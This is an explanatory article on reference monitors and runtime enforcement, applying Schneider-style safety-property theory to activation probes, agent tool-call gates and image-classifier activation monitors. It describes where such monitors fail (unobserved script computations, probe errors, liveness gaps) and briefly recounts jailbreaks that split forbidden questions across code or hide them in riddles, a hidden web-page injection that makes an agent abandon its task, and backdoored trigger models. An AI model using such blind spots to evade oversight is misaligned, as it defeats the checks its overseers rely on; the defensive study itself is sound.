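# Reference monitors and runtime enforcement applied to neural network activations

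## The reference monitor and the parts of a neural network it could watch

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A small program could read some of these numbers as the model writes and stop the answer when they resemble those that usually accompany, for example, instructions for making a nerve agent. The user would then see a partial answer followed by a refusal. Similar programs are already in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research that led Google DeepMind to add classifiers that read activations to public versions of its Gemini model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

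Since the early 1970s, computer security researchers have studied mechanisms that watch a program run and step in when it is about to do something forbidden. They call the ideal version a reference monitor, and the general activity runtime enforcement. They have also worked out which rules such a mechanism can enforce and which it can't, however well it is designed. Applying this theory to neural network activations is recent, and it isn't obvious that the theory fits, because an activation is a list of numbers whose meaning someone has to infer, whereas a request to open a file names the file.

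### Anderson's reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share the same computer, and many of those users wrote and ran their own programs. It commissioned a study from James Anderson's consulting firm. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) worried about malicious users, who are authorised to log in but use that access to take over the operating system. Locks, guards and encrypted lines cannot stop them, so the defence has to be part of whatever controls the execution of programs.

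The reference monitor is the idea of checking every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson (1972) proposed this check in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* and traced the idea to earlier work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning, who had modeled which users and programs may access which resources.

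When a program asks the operating system to open a file, it passes along a path and the operations it wants, such as reading or writing. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter on secure operating systems, describes how a reference monitor checks this request. A hook in the system's code catches the request before anything happens to the file. An authorization module then identifies the process, object and operation involved. A policy store looks up that combination in a table, the access matrix, and returns yes or no. In the chapter's sample matrix, Process 1 may read and write File 2 but Process 2 may only read it, so Process 2 can't open the file for writing. A single request can require several checks, because the system also has to authorize a search of each directory along the path.

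Anderson attached three requirements to any real mechanism that implements the idea.

- It must always be invoked. If some route to the disk avoids the hook, a program that finds the route can read anything. Any code that runs without the check becomes part of the security mechanism, and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
- It must be tamper-proof. A program that can edit the access matrix can grant itself whatever it likes. Ordinary file permissions fall short here, since a process that owns a file may hand out rights to it, and a malicious process will.
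- It must be small enough to verify, or in Anderson's words "subject to analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured".

The last requirement came from experience with the alternative, hiring a team to break into the system. Such a team can find flaws, but Anderson pointed out that if it finds none, nobody knows whether the system is secure.

A commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system, met none of the requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But to read or write a device, the program had to call the supervisor, the privileged core of the operating system, and most of the supervisor ran with the register's check suspended. The mechanism was therefore not always invoked. If the supervisor itself is counted as the mechanism, it had 200,000 to 300,000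 instructions, far too many to verify. Several teams had also already broken into the system, so it was not protected against tampering.

### Runs, events and policies

A run is one execution of a system, recorded as a sequence of events, which are the steps the monitor can observe. Schneider, who formalized the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), deliberately left open what counts as a step. It can be a single action, a higher-level operation or a whole program state. For a language model, the events could be emitted tokens, calls to outside tools, or vectors of activations. A monitor can't act on a distinction that its events don't record, so the choice of events limits which rules it can enforce.

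A policy is a rule that specifies which runs, or which sets of runs, are acceptable. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send a message after it has read a file. A monitor for this policy has to remember whether a read has happened, because sending is allowed before a read but not after one. Policies about information flow, such as a rule that a program's output must not depend on a secret, apply to sets of runs. Nobody can check such a rule from one run, because it concerns what the output would have been if the secret had been different. Schneider's theory uses two notions, safety properties and security automata, to determine which policies a monitor can enforce by stopping a run.

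### What a transformer computes while it writes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, and passes on a new list. The numbers in that new list are the layer's activations. They change with every token, while the weights stay the same for every input.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which start by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the rest of the computation in terms of a residual stream. Every layer reads the token's vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Information that one layer adds stays there unless a later layer actively removes it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI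 from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. The attention part, Attn, brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, in these models always earlier ones. The MLP part (for multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Thanks to attention, the vector at the tenth word of an answer can carry information about the previous nine words and about the whole prompt before them. This is why one vector can be worth reading at all.

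A model produces many vectors, though. Each has from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, and GPT-3, a large model from 2020, had 96 layers. A hypothetical model with 50 layers and 8,000 numbers per vector would produce 200 million residual stream numbers for a 500-token answer. In practice, a monitor reads a small fraction of these numbers. Kramár and colleagues use a single layer from the middle of the model.

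After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The prompt passes through the layers before the model writes any of the answer. From then on, each new token adds one vector per layer. A monitor can therefore inspect the vectors for the token just written before the model chooses the next one.

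### Reading an activation and changing one

The simplest tool for reading a concept out of activations is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), introduced for studying what the intermediate layers of a network do. Policing anyone was not the purpose. A developer runs labelled texts through the model, some that contain the concept and some that don't, collects the vectors $h$ at a chosen layer, and fits a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that separate the two groups. On new text the probe computes

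$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w \cdot h$ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products, and $\sigma$ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The monitor fires if $p$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

As a three-dimensional example, let $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $b = -1$ and the activation $h = (1.5, 0.4, 0.8)$. The weighted sum is $3 - 0.4 + 0.4 = 3$, adding $b$ gives 2, and $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88. A monitor with a threshold of 0.8 fires on this activation, but one with a threshold of 0.9 does not.

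Text has many tokens, so a probe needs a way to combine their scores. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's paper on defending its Claude models, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) score every token as the answer streams out. While training the probe, they average the scores over a sliding window of neighbouring tokens, because otherwise one token with an unusually high activation could cause a whole answer to be flagged.

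A probe that scores well shows that information about the concept is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely correlates with the concept, as Barez and colleagues warn. A reliable correlate may be good enough for raising an alarm, as long as new inputs don't break the correlation.

Activations can also be changed in mid-computation, which researchers call steering. The operation is an addition,

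$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is a vector of the same length as $h$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common recipe for $v$ is to average the activations over texts that show some behaviour and subtract the average over texts that don't. A probe's weights $w$ can serve as well, so the direction that a monitor reads can also be the direction along which it pushes. If $v$ has length 1, the addition raises $v \cdot h$ by exactly $\alpha$. What the remaining layers then make of the altered vector, nobody can read off from the formula. They have to try it.

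Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Assistant Axis*, on three models with public weights. Their $v$ was the difference between a model's average activations when answering as its usual assistant self and when playing other characters. They added a multiple of $v$ at a middle layer, at every token. Pushing the activations slightly away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on another identity completely, and pushing harder often produced mystical, theatrical writing.

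### Misses and false alarms

The file check looks up an exact entry in a table, but a probe makes an estimate, which can be wrong in two ways. The monitor can let a violation through (a miss) or block a compliant event (a false alarm). The miss rate is the share of violations that it lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of compliant events that it blocks. Machine-learning papers usually call these the "false negative rate" and "false positive rate".

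If 100 of 10,000 conversations violate the policy, a monitor that flags 90 of them and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones has a miss rate of 10% (10/100) and a false alarm rate of 1% (99/9,900). More than half of the 189 conversations it flags are harmless, because harmless conversations far outnumber violations. Raising the threshold would remove some of these false alarms, but the monitor would usually miss more violations.

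Developers often publish a different number, the share of all traffic that their monitor flags. In the example, this share is 1.89%. For the system of Cunningham and colleagues, it was 0.05% on real traffic, compared with 0.38% for a predecessor. If nearly all traffic is harmless, a flagged share of 0.05% means the false alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%. The flagged share doesn't measure how much harmful traffic the monitor misses. To find that out, people have to attack the system on purpose, as Anthropic had them do for more than 1,700 hours.

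### Where a monitor can sit

A monitor on the input text checks the prompt before the model writes anything, so it can block a request before any harmful token is generated. But it has no access to the answer the model would have given. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, scattered them across a computer program, a few words per function, and told the model to put them together.

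A monitor on the activations can read the vectors of the prompt, of the answer, or both. It can stop the model between two tokens, or change a vector and let the model continue. Reading the vectors takes little extra compute, since the model has already computed them, and it sometimes reveals things that are not evident from the prompt. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models that others had deliberately trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. A linear probe, fitted without any examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, gave a triggered input a higher score than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to an unusually wide gap between the activations on triggered and ordinary inputs, so it is a favourable case. The advantage is less clear elsewhere. *How Much Do Activation Monitors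 Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) cites recent studies in which predictors that use activations did not consistently beat predictors that use only the text.

A monitor on the output text can read an answer and withhold it before it reaches the user. If the answer streams to the screen, the monitor can't withhold text the user has already seen. The answer can also look harmless when read without the prompt. In another attack from the Anthropic paper, the prompt sets a riddle about the "marriage" of "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", and the answer explains how to make hydrochloric acid without naming any chemicals. A monitor that reads the prompt and answer together has a better chance of decoding it.

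The last position matters for agents, models whose output can trigger actions such as running a command or sending an email. The monitor sits between the model and its tools, much as Anderson's mechanism sits between a program and the disk. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) defines a reference monitor that intercepts each effect the agent attempts and allows or denies it according to a contract and the run so far. The monitor needs no access to the agent's internal state. The proof that it enforces the contract assumes that every effect passes through the monitor and that the monitor identifies each one correctly, but assumes nothing about how the model behaves. The gates in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) also base their decisions on the history of past effects. A monitor in this position can block the deletion of a database, but it can't block dangerous advice given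 in plain conversation, because no tool call takes place.

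## What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Some limits on a monitor depend on where it is placed. For example, a monitor that checks only tool calls cannot block dangerous advice. Other limits apply wherever it is placed, because a basic monitor can observe only the run so far, and its only possible action is to end the run. Schneider proved that these two restrictions alone prevent such a monitor from enforcing whole classes of policies.

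### Three conditions on a policy

Let $\Sigma_S$ be the set of all runs that a system $S$ could produce. Some runs may be infinite, since a program such as an operating system can run indefinitely. Schneider defined a policy as a predicate $\mathcal{P}$ on such sets, and $S$ complies if $\mathcal{P}(\Sigma_S)$ is true.

The definition is deliberately broad and even covers the policy that nobody can infer one variable, $x$, from another, $y$. A system that can produce every conceivable run complies, because $x$ and $y$ occur in every combination. Removing all the runs in which $x$ and $y$ differ leaves a system that violates the policy, although it does nothing the original system couldn't do.

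A monitor can't detect a violation like that because it observes only a single run, up to the present event. A policy therefore has to meet three conditions for a monitor to enforce it.

The policy must judge each run on its own. There has to be a predicate $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$ on single runs such that, for any set of runs $\Pi$,

$$\mathcal{P}(\Pi) \iff \hat{\mathcal{P}}(\sigma) \text{ for every run } \sigma \in \Pi$$

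Computer scientists call a policy of this form a property. The policy about $x$ and $y$ is instead a hyperproperty, a policy on sets of runs. In a later talk, *Science of Security*, Schneider notes that a monitor also can't enforce the policy that a program's average execution time is three seconds. A ten-second run doesn't violate this policy if enough of the other runs are short.

Later steps must also never repair a violation. If a finite run $\tau$ violates the policy, so must $\tau$ followed by any continuation $\sigma$:

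$$\neg\hat{\mathcal{P}}(\tau) \implies \neg\hat{\mathcal{P}}(\tau\sigma) \text{ for every } \sigma$$

Suppose a bank requires every withdrawal from one account to have a matching deposit in another. A transfer violates this policy after the withdrawal and satisfies it again once the deposit is made. A monitor must therefore either stop every transfer or allow the withdrawal and risk that the program halts before making the deposit.

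Finally, every violation must show after finitely many steps. Writing $\sigma[..i]$ for the first $i$ events of $\sigma$,

$$\neg\hat{\mathcal{P}}(\sigma) \implies \neg\hat{\mathcal{P}}(\sigma[..i]) \text{ for some } i$$

A monitor that can only stop a run cannot exactly enforce the policy that a model's answer must end at some point. Only an endless answer violates this policy, and no finite part of it is enough to establish the violation, because the next token could always be the last. A developer can cut off every answer at 10,000 tokens, but that is a stricter policy, which also forbids an answer that would have ended at token 10,001.

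### Safety and liveness

Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, a notion that Schneider took from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. A set of runs $\Gamma$ is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \iff \text{there is an } i \text{ such that } \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma \text{ for every } \tau$$

In other words, every violating run has a point of no return, after which no continuation can make it comply.

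These conditions imply the definition. Suppose $\sigma$ violates a policy that meets them. Some finite beginning of $\sigma$ then violates the policy too, because every violation occurs within finitely many steps. Later steps never repair a violation, so every continuation of that beginning also violates the policy, as the definition requires.

The argument also works in reverse. A safety property is a set of single runs, so whether a run satisfies it depends only on that run. Every violating run has a finite beginning that violates the property however it continues, even if no steps are added, so the beginning is itself a violation. A finite violating run already contains such a beginning, so adding more steps can't make it satisfy the property.

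By Schneider's theorem, a monitor that works by stopping runs can enforce only safety properties. Some safety properties are still unenforceable, because a monitor can't stop everything it can observe.

A monitor can enforce ordinary access control by stopping a run. If only Alice may read a file, the rule is broken as soon as someone else tries to read it. Many rules for agents can be enforced the same way. *What Can Be Enforced?* gives the example of an assistant that must send nothing more once the user has revoked its access. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a monitor for agents' tool calls, uses a rule from a driving system in which software must validate an estimate of the camera's motion before another component uses it to find moving objects. In a recorded run, an agent skipped the validation, but each call looked normal and the final output passed its format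 check. To detect the violation, a monitor has to record which estimate the first component produced and look for a validation of that same estimate.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite part of a run can violate it. "Every request gets a reply" is a liveness property, because however long the user has waited, the reply may still come. Schneider illustrates the difference with a customer who pays for a service. After the payment, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, so a seller who does nothing complies with the policy the monitor enforces.

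The same gap appears in monitors for agents. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that *Sapien*, a policy engine from Google, provides safety but not liveness. If an attacker's hidden text in a web page persuades the agent to give up its task, the agent makes no unauthorized tool call, so the engine has nothing to block. VIGIL accepts rules that require some step to happen later in the run, but it checks them only when the run ends, too late to block anything.

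### Soundness and transparency

Removing runs from a system never makes it violate a safety property. A monitor for a strict policy therefore also enforces every laxer one, and two monitors running together enforce both of their policies. An awkward consequence is that a monitor can "enforce" any satisfiable safety property by stopping every run before it starts.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) states two requirements that Schneider's paper left implicit. Soundness means that whatever the monitor lets through complies with the policy. Transparency means that the monitor leaves compliant runs unchanged. Both are needed because a monitor could be sound by stopping every run, or transparent by never intervening. For gates on tool calls, *What Can Be Enforced?* applies transparency at every step, so as long as the proposed actions comply, the gate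 must not block or alter any of them, even temporarily.

Designers sometimes give up a little transparency on purpose. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents, which write and run their own commands. If a script reads file A and then writes to file B, the monitor treats B as containing data from A, even though the script may have written something unrelated. This avoids missing a leak but causes some false alarms. On two benchmarks, the monitor blocked every attack whose actions its tracing could capture, and blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs.

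### The security automaton

To describe how a monitor reaches its decisions, Schneider used a state machine, the security automaton. It consists of

- a countable set $Q$ of states,
- a set $Q_0 \subseteq Q$ of initial states,
- a countable set $I$ of input symbols, one for each possible event,
- a transition function $\delta$, which takes a state and an event and returns the set of states that may come next.

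The automaton keeps track of a set $Q'$ of current states, which starts out as $Q_0$. When it reads an event $s$, it replaces $Q'$ with

$$\bigcup_{q \in Q'} \delta(q, s)$$

the union of all the states that it can reach from the current ones. If this set is empty, no transition is possible, and the monitor stops the run before the event takes place.

The policy that forbids sending a message after reading a file needs only two states, $q_{nfr}$ ("no file read", the initial state) and $q_{fr}$ ("file read"). Its transitions are

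$$\delta(q_{nfr}, s) = \begin{cases} \{q_{fr}\} & \text{if } s \text{ is a FileRead} \\ \{q_{nfr}\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$\delta(q_{fr}, s) = \begin{cases} \varnothing & \text{if } s \text{ is a Send} \\ \{q_{fr}\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Nothing leads back from $q_{fr}$ to $q_{nfr}$, so a program that has read a file can never send again.

The same automaton works for a language model agent if "private data read" replaces FileRead and "message sent" replaces Send. Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a meeting with a customer. The agent looks up the venue, asks a colleague which day suits, opens the customer's file, works out a price and then tries to email the result.

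| Step | Event | State before | Monitor's response | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | web search | $q_{nfr}$ | allow | $q_{nfr}$ |
| 2 | message sent | $q_{nfr}$ | allow | $q_{nfr}$ |
| 3 | private data read | $q_{nfr}$ | allow | $q_{fr}$ |
| 4 | calculation | $q_{fr}$ | allow | $q_{fr}$ |
| 5 | message sent | $q_{fr}$ | stop the run | none |

Steps 2 and 5 are the same kind of event, and only the automaton's state distinguishes them. It is a crude automaton, though, because it stops the email at step 5 even if the email contains nothing from the customer's file.

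Tether keeps a more detailed memory by attaching a label, such as Public or Sensitive, to each file. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the copy changed the report's label from Public to Sensitive. It would still allow the agent to upload an unrelated public file.

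Keeping a set of current states, rather than one, helps when a run could be following any of several permitted routes. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to forward an invoice from a company called Acme and answer a question from Bob, in either order. Both tasks begin with an inbox search. The first search could belong to either task, so Sapien keeps both possibilities. After the second search, there are still two possibilities, because either search could have been for the invoice and the other for Bob's question. The agent then forwards an email that only the second search found, which rules out the possibility that the first search was for the invoice. Sapien denies a call only if none of the remaining possibilities permits it.

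When Sapien denies a call, it tells the agent why and lets the agent try something else. Strictly speaking, this makes it a simple edit automaton, a monitor that can suppress or insert events instead of only stopping the run. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) classifies a gate that refuses bookings the same way, and notes that the gate can prevent a wrong action but can't make the agent take the right one.

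If actions are irreversible, a gate that refuses a call instead of ending the run can still enforce only safety properties, which is Schneider's limit. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves this for gates that may allow, block or replace each action. It also proves a converse, that a gate whose predicates are always correct can enforce every satisfiable safety property for which its memory can track whether the run so far complies.

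### What the monitor needs from the system

A monitor enforces a policy by simulating the automaton alongside the system. Each step the system is about to take becomes an input symbol. Schneider noted that this relies on assumptions about memory, control and integrity.

A security automaton may have infinitely many states, but a real computer has finite memory. For example, a policy might require that a variable always equals the sum of all its previous values, so the monitor has to store a sum that can grow without bound. Schneider didn't expect this to matter in practice, because real policies need only modest storage. A typical policy might set a fixed limit on how much an agent can transfer to any one recipient per day, which the monitor can enforce by storing one running total per recipient per day.

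Control means that the monitor can prevent the next event. A safety property may fail this requirement. Suppose the policy is that nobody may wait more than five seconds for a printer. This is a safety property because once someone has waited longer than that, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. But the monitor can't prevent the violation by stopping the program, because time keeps passing and the user is still waiting.

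If the limit is five execution steps instead, a monitor can enforce the policy by stopping the program after the fifth step, so the sixth never happens. The user still doesn't get the printer. The monitor has prevented the violation only in the sense that the policy counts execution steps and the stopped program takes no more of them.

Integrity means that the monitor is always invoked and is tamper-proof, which are two of Anderson's requirements. With agents, it is hard to ensure that the monitor sees every event. VIGIL, for instance, assumes that the component that records tool calls misses none. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor cannot see anything a script computes internally, without a tool call.

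To address this problem, Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records its low-level requests to the operating system, and uses them to work out what the command did. Tether applies the changes to the real files only if the policy permits everything the command did. Sistla and colleagues used proof-checking software to prove several facts about how their policy engine handles actions such as "copy" and "upload". These guarantees depend on the translation from low-level requests into actions, which they tested but did not prove correct. A program can copy a file in many ways, and if the translation misses one, the monitor keeps the wrong label and may allow a leak.

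Schneider had seen this difficulty in the two-state example. The automaton enforces the policy only if the predicate Send is true of every way to send a message, including obscure ones deep inside the system, so someone has to find them all.

### Events that a monitor can only observe

The waiting-time example suggests a general distinction, which Basin and colleagues added to the theory. A monitor can prevent controllable events but can only register observable ones. Clock ticks are observable, and so are failures, because a monitor that could prevent failures would not need a policy about them.

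Two of their policies look alike, but a monitor can enforce only the first. That policy forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can refuse every login until enough ticks have passed. The second policy requires a delivery within three time units of each request. If three ticks pass after a request without a delivery, the run still complies, but a fourth tick violates the policy, and the monitor can't refuse a tick. It could refuse all requests, but that would also block runs in which the delivery would have arrived on time, so the monitor would not be transparent.

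With this distinction, Basin and colleagues were able to give conditions that are sufficient as well as necessary. If a program can recognize which finite runs are possible at all, a monitor can enforce a policy exactly when

- every violating run has a beginning that does not end in an observable-only event and that no continuation can bring back into compliance,
- a program can decide, for any finite run, whether it is the beginning of a compliant run,
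- the empty run complies.

The first condition is Lamport's definition of safety plus the requirement that the monitor be able to act no later than the step at which a violation becomes irreversible. The second condition rules out policies that no computer can check.

A designer may also want to know in advance whether a policy is enforceable. An algorithm can always determine this for policies written as finite-state machines, although it may take a very long time. Basin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always do this for policies written as pushdown automata, which are state machines that can also store an unlimited stack of symbols.

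### Monitoring, static analysis and program rewriting

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with two other ways to control a program. Static analysis accepts or rejects a program before it runs, and program rewriting modifies the program before it runs.

Static analysis can enforce a policy if an algorithm can decide, for every program and in finite time, whether the program complies. For example, an analyser can check "halts within 100 steps" by trying every possible input of up to 100 symbols, because a program can read no more than that in 100 steps. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it complies with "never overwrites the boot sector" (the part of a disk that starts the computer). Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and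 Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

A monitor doesn't need to predict whether a program will write to the boot sector, because it can stop the program just before the write. In the model of Hamlen and colleagues, the monitor can also read the program's text, so it could run any static analysis when the program loads. This makes monitoring strictly more powerful than static analysis. In practice, though, static analysis has the advantage that it doesn't slow the program down or leave a half-finished computation to clean up.

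A program rewriter must produce a program that complies with the policy (soundness), and if the original program already complied, the new one must be equivalent to it (transparency). Rewriting can enforce some policies that no monitor can. Suppose a directory contains a secret file, and an untrusted program must behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. A monitor would have to know what the program would have done without the file. Running a second copy without the file doesn't help, because the two copies may be equivalent overall without matching step by step, and the monitor could wait forever for one to catch up. A rewriter can change the program so that every directory listing leaves out the secret file, without having to find out whether the original program would have violated the policy.

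The comparison also exposed a flaw in the earlier theory. Hamlen and colleagues found that some policies meet Schneider's conditions, and an algorithm can check them on any finite run, but a monitor still can't enforce them properly. One reason is that the monitor's intervention may break the policy. If a policy requires a program to perform a certain action before it ends, a monitor that can only end the program can't intervene before that action without breaking the policy. Similarly, stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may do the damage that the policy was meant to prevent.

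The other reason is timing. Suppose a service lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. When a program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to the next program. The policy forbids a program from using the resource after that signal. A monitor detects a violation when the first program uses the resource again, but by then a second program may be using it too.

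Hamlen and colleagues concluded that a monitor can truly enforce a policy only if the policy meets the earlier conditions and a rewriter could also enforce it. A monitor can always detect violations of such policies in time to prevent them.

### When the events are activations

The proof of the theorem doesn't depend on what the events are. The security automaton needs a countable set of possible events and computable predicates on them. Activations satisfy both requirements. Computers store them with limited precision, so there are finitely many possible vectors of a given length, and a program can check whether a probe's score exceeds a threshold with a little arithmetic.

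"Once the probe's score has exceeded 0.8, the model emits no more tokens" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it soundly and transparently. The monitor has to act on the tokens because the model has already computed an activation vector by the time the monitor reads it. In the terms of Basin and colleagues, the vector is an observable event and the next token is a controllable one. A monitor that can only stop the run can't enforce a policy that forbids certain vectors, but it can prevent the model from writing anything after such a vector occurs.

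The probe's score matters only as a sign that the model has begun to explain how to make a nerve agent, which is when the developer wants it to stop. The theorem assumes a predicate that is true exactly when this happens. An engineer can write such a predicate for file operations or for sending messages by studying the system's code, although finding every way to send a message is laborious. No specification identifies the activation vectors that correspond to explaining how to make a nerve agent, so the designer has to rely on a probe, which makes mistakes.

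Policies are hard to specify precisely even for tool calls. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that enforcement guarantees depend on a policy in a formal language and, typically, a well-defined vocabulary of actions, and that both are hard to establish for agents. A program can check some policies of the email assistant in *What Can Be Enforced?* exactly, such as a cap on transfers. Another policy forbids the assistant to send personal information to unapproved recipients, but deciding whether a text contains personal information requires judgment. Nearly every predicate of interest for activations also requires judgment.

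Because an automaton keeps its state, a single probe error can also affect later decisions. Suppose a probe supplies the predicate "private data read" for the agent arranging a meeting. If the probe fails to detect that the agent has opened the customer's file, the automaton stays in $q_{nfr}$ and allows every later message. If the probe classifies a public web page as private data, the automaton moves to $q_{fr}$, and the monitor stops the run at the next message, even if that message is harmless. In both cases the monitor correctly enforces the policy as the probe defines it.

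## Image classifiers checked against recorded activation patterns

A monitor's guarantees depend on exact predicates, but a probe supplies only estimates. The first researchers to apply runtime monitoring inside a neural network avoided this problem by asking a simpler question that a program can answer without error, namely whether the network had produced a similar activation on its training data.

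Researchers have checked image classifiers against recorded activation patterns, often with self-driving cars in mind. A classifier with ten classes assigns every image to one of the ten, whatever the image shows, often with high confidence. In the tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits. For about 4,000 of them, the network gave one digit a probability of 0.95 or more.

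### On-off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, knew of no earlier work in runtime verification on this problem. Their monitor records which neurons are active in a layer close to the output. Each neuron computes one of the numbers in a layer's list. The layer uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron counts as active if its value is above zero and inactive otherwise. The state of a layer with four neurons is then a pattern such as 0110.

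After the network has finished training, the designer builds the monitor in three steps.

1. Run every training image through the network again.
2. Whenever the network correctly assigns an image to a class $c$, add the image's pattern to a set $Z_c^0$.
3. Choose a number $\gamma$ and add every pattern that differs from a recorded one in at most $\gamma$ positions.

The number of positions in which two patterns differ is their Hamming distance, $H$. The finished set, which Cheng and colleagues call the network's "comfort zone" for the class, is

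$$Z_c^\gamma = \{\,p : H(p,q) \le \gamma \text{ for some } q \in Z_c^0\,\}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, for example, a monitor that has recorded the pattern 001 also accepts 101, 011 and 000. When the network assigns a new image to class $c$, the monitor looks up the image's pattern in $Z_c^\gamma$ and warns if it isn't there.

The third step matters because a layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, and a training set of 60,000 images covers only a tiny fraction of them. The monitor stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a graph that branches on one neuron at a time, to keep the lookup fast. These diagrams become impractical at around 200 neurons, so in larger layers the monitor tracks only the neurons with the most influence on the class.

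### Boxes around the recorded values

An on-off pattern ignores how strongly each neuron responds. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, record ranges of values instead. For each class, their algorithm

1. collects the layer's activation vectors for the training images that the network classifies correctly,
2. groups nearby vectors into clusters, adding clusters until one more brings little improvement,
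3. records the smallest and largest value of each neuron within each cluster.

The recorded ranges of a cluster form a box. The monitor accepts a classification if the new vector lies in one of the boxes for the predicted class, and otherwise replaces the answer with "do not know". Storing a box takes two numbers per neuron, regardless of how many images were used to build it. When Henzinger and colleagues tried to build the on-off monitor for all 84 neurons of a layer, their computer ran out of memory.

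In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) added a second set of boxes, around the vectors of training images that the network wrongly assigned to the class. Their monitor accepts a vector that lies only in a box for correct answers, returns "uncertain" if it lies in boxes of both kinds, and rejects everything else.

They illustrate this with a network that has two output neurons and predicts class 1 when the first neuron has the larger value. Four training images of class 1 produce the vectors (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). Two images of class 2, which the network mistakes for class 1, produce (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381).

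A single box around the four correct vectors runs from 0.078 to 0.79 for the first neuron and from 0.062 to 0.71 for the second, so it also contains both mistakes. Clustering splits the correct vectors into two pairs with much smaller boxes, [0.078, 0.222] × [0.062, 0.162] and [0.69, 0.79] × [0.61, 0.71]. Neither overlaps the box around the mistakes, [0.289, 0.389] × [0.281, 0.381].

| New vector | Verdict with one box for correct answers | Verdict with two boxes |
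|---|---|---|
| (0.14, 0.13) | accept | accept |
| (0.34, 0.33) | uncertain | reject |
| (0.58, 0.56) | accept | reject |

The last vector lies in the gap between the two clusters, which the single box also covers. The training vector closest to it, (0.566, 0.614), came from another class 2 image, which the network classified correctly.

Wu and colleagues tested their monitors on real images, mixing 10,000 handwritten digits with 10,000 pictures of clothing. The monitors raised few false alarms but missed many of the clothing pictures. Using smaller clusters reduced the misses. Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and tested them on all of them, using digits, clothing, small photographs and German traffic signs. Simply rejecting low-confidence answers worked poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes.

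### Widening the region

Every monitor of this kind has a setting that enlarges the recorded region. For the on-off monitor, this setting is $\gamma$. The table shows results on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where the network misclassified 1.19% of the images. Cheng and colleagues report the second and third columns, and the other two follow from them if a misclassified image counts as a violation.

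| Distance $\gamma$ | Images flagged | Share of flagged images misclassified | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 31% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 63% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 84% | 0.4% |

At distance 2, a warning is more likely to indicate an error, with nearly a third of the flagged images misclassified, but the monitor now misses five out of six errors.

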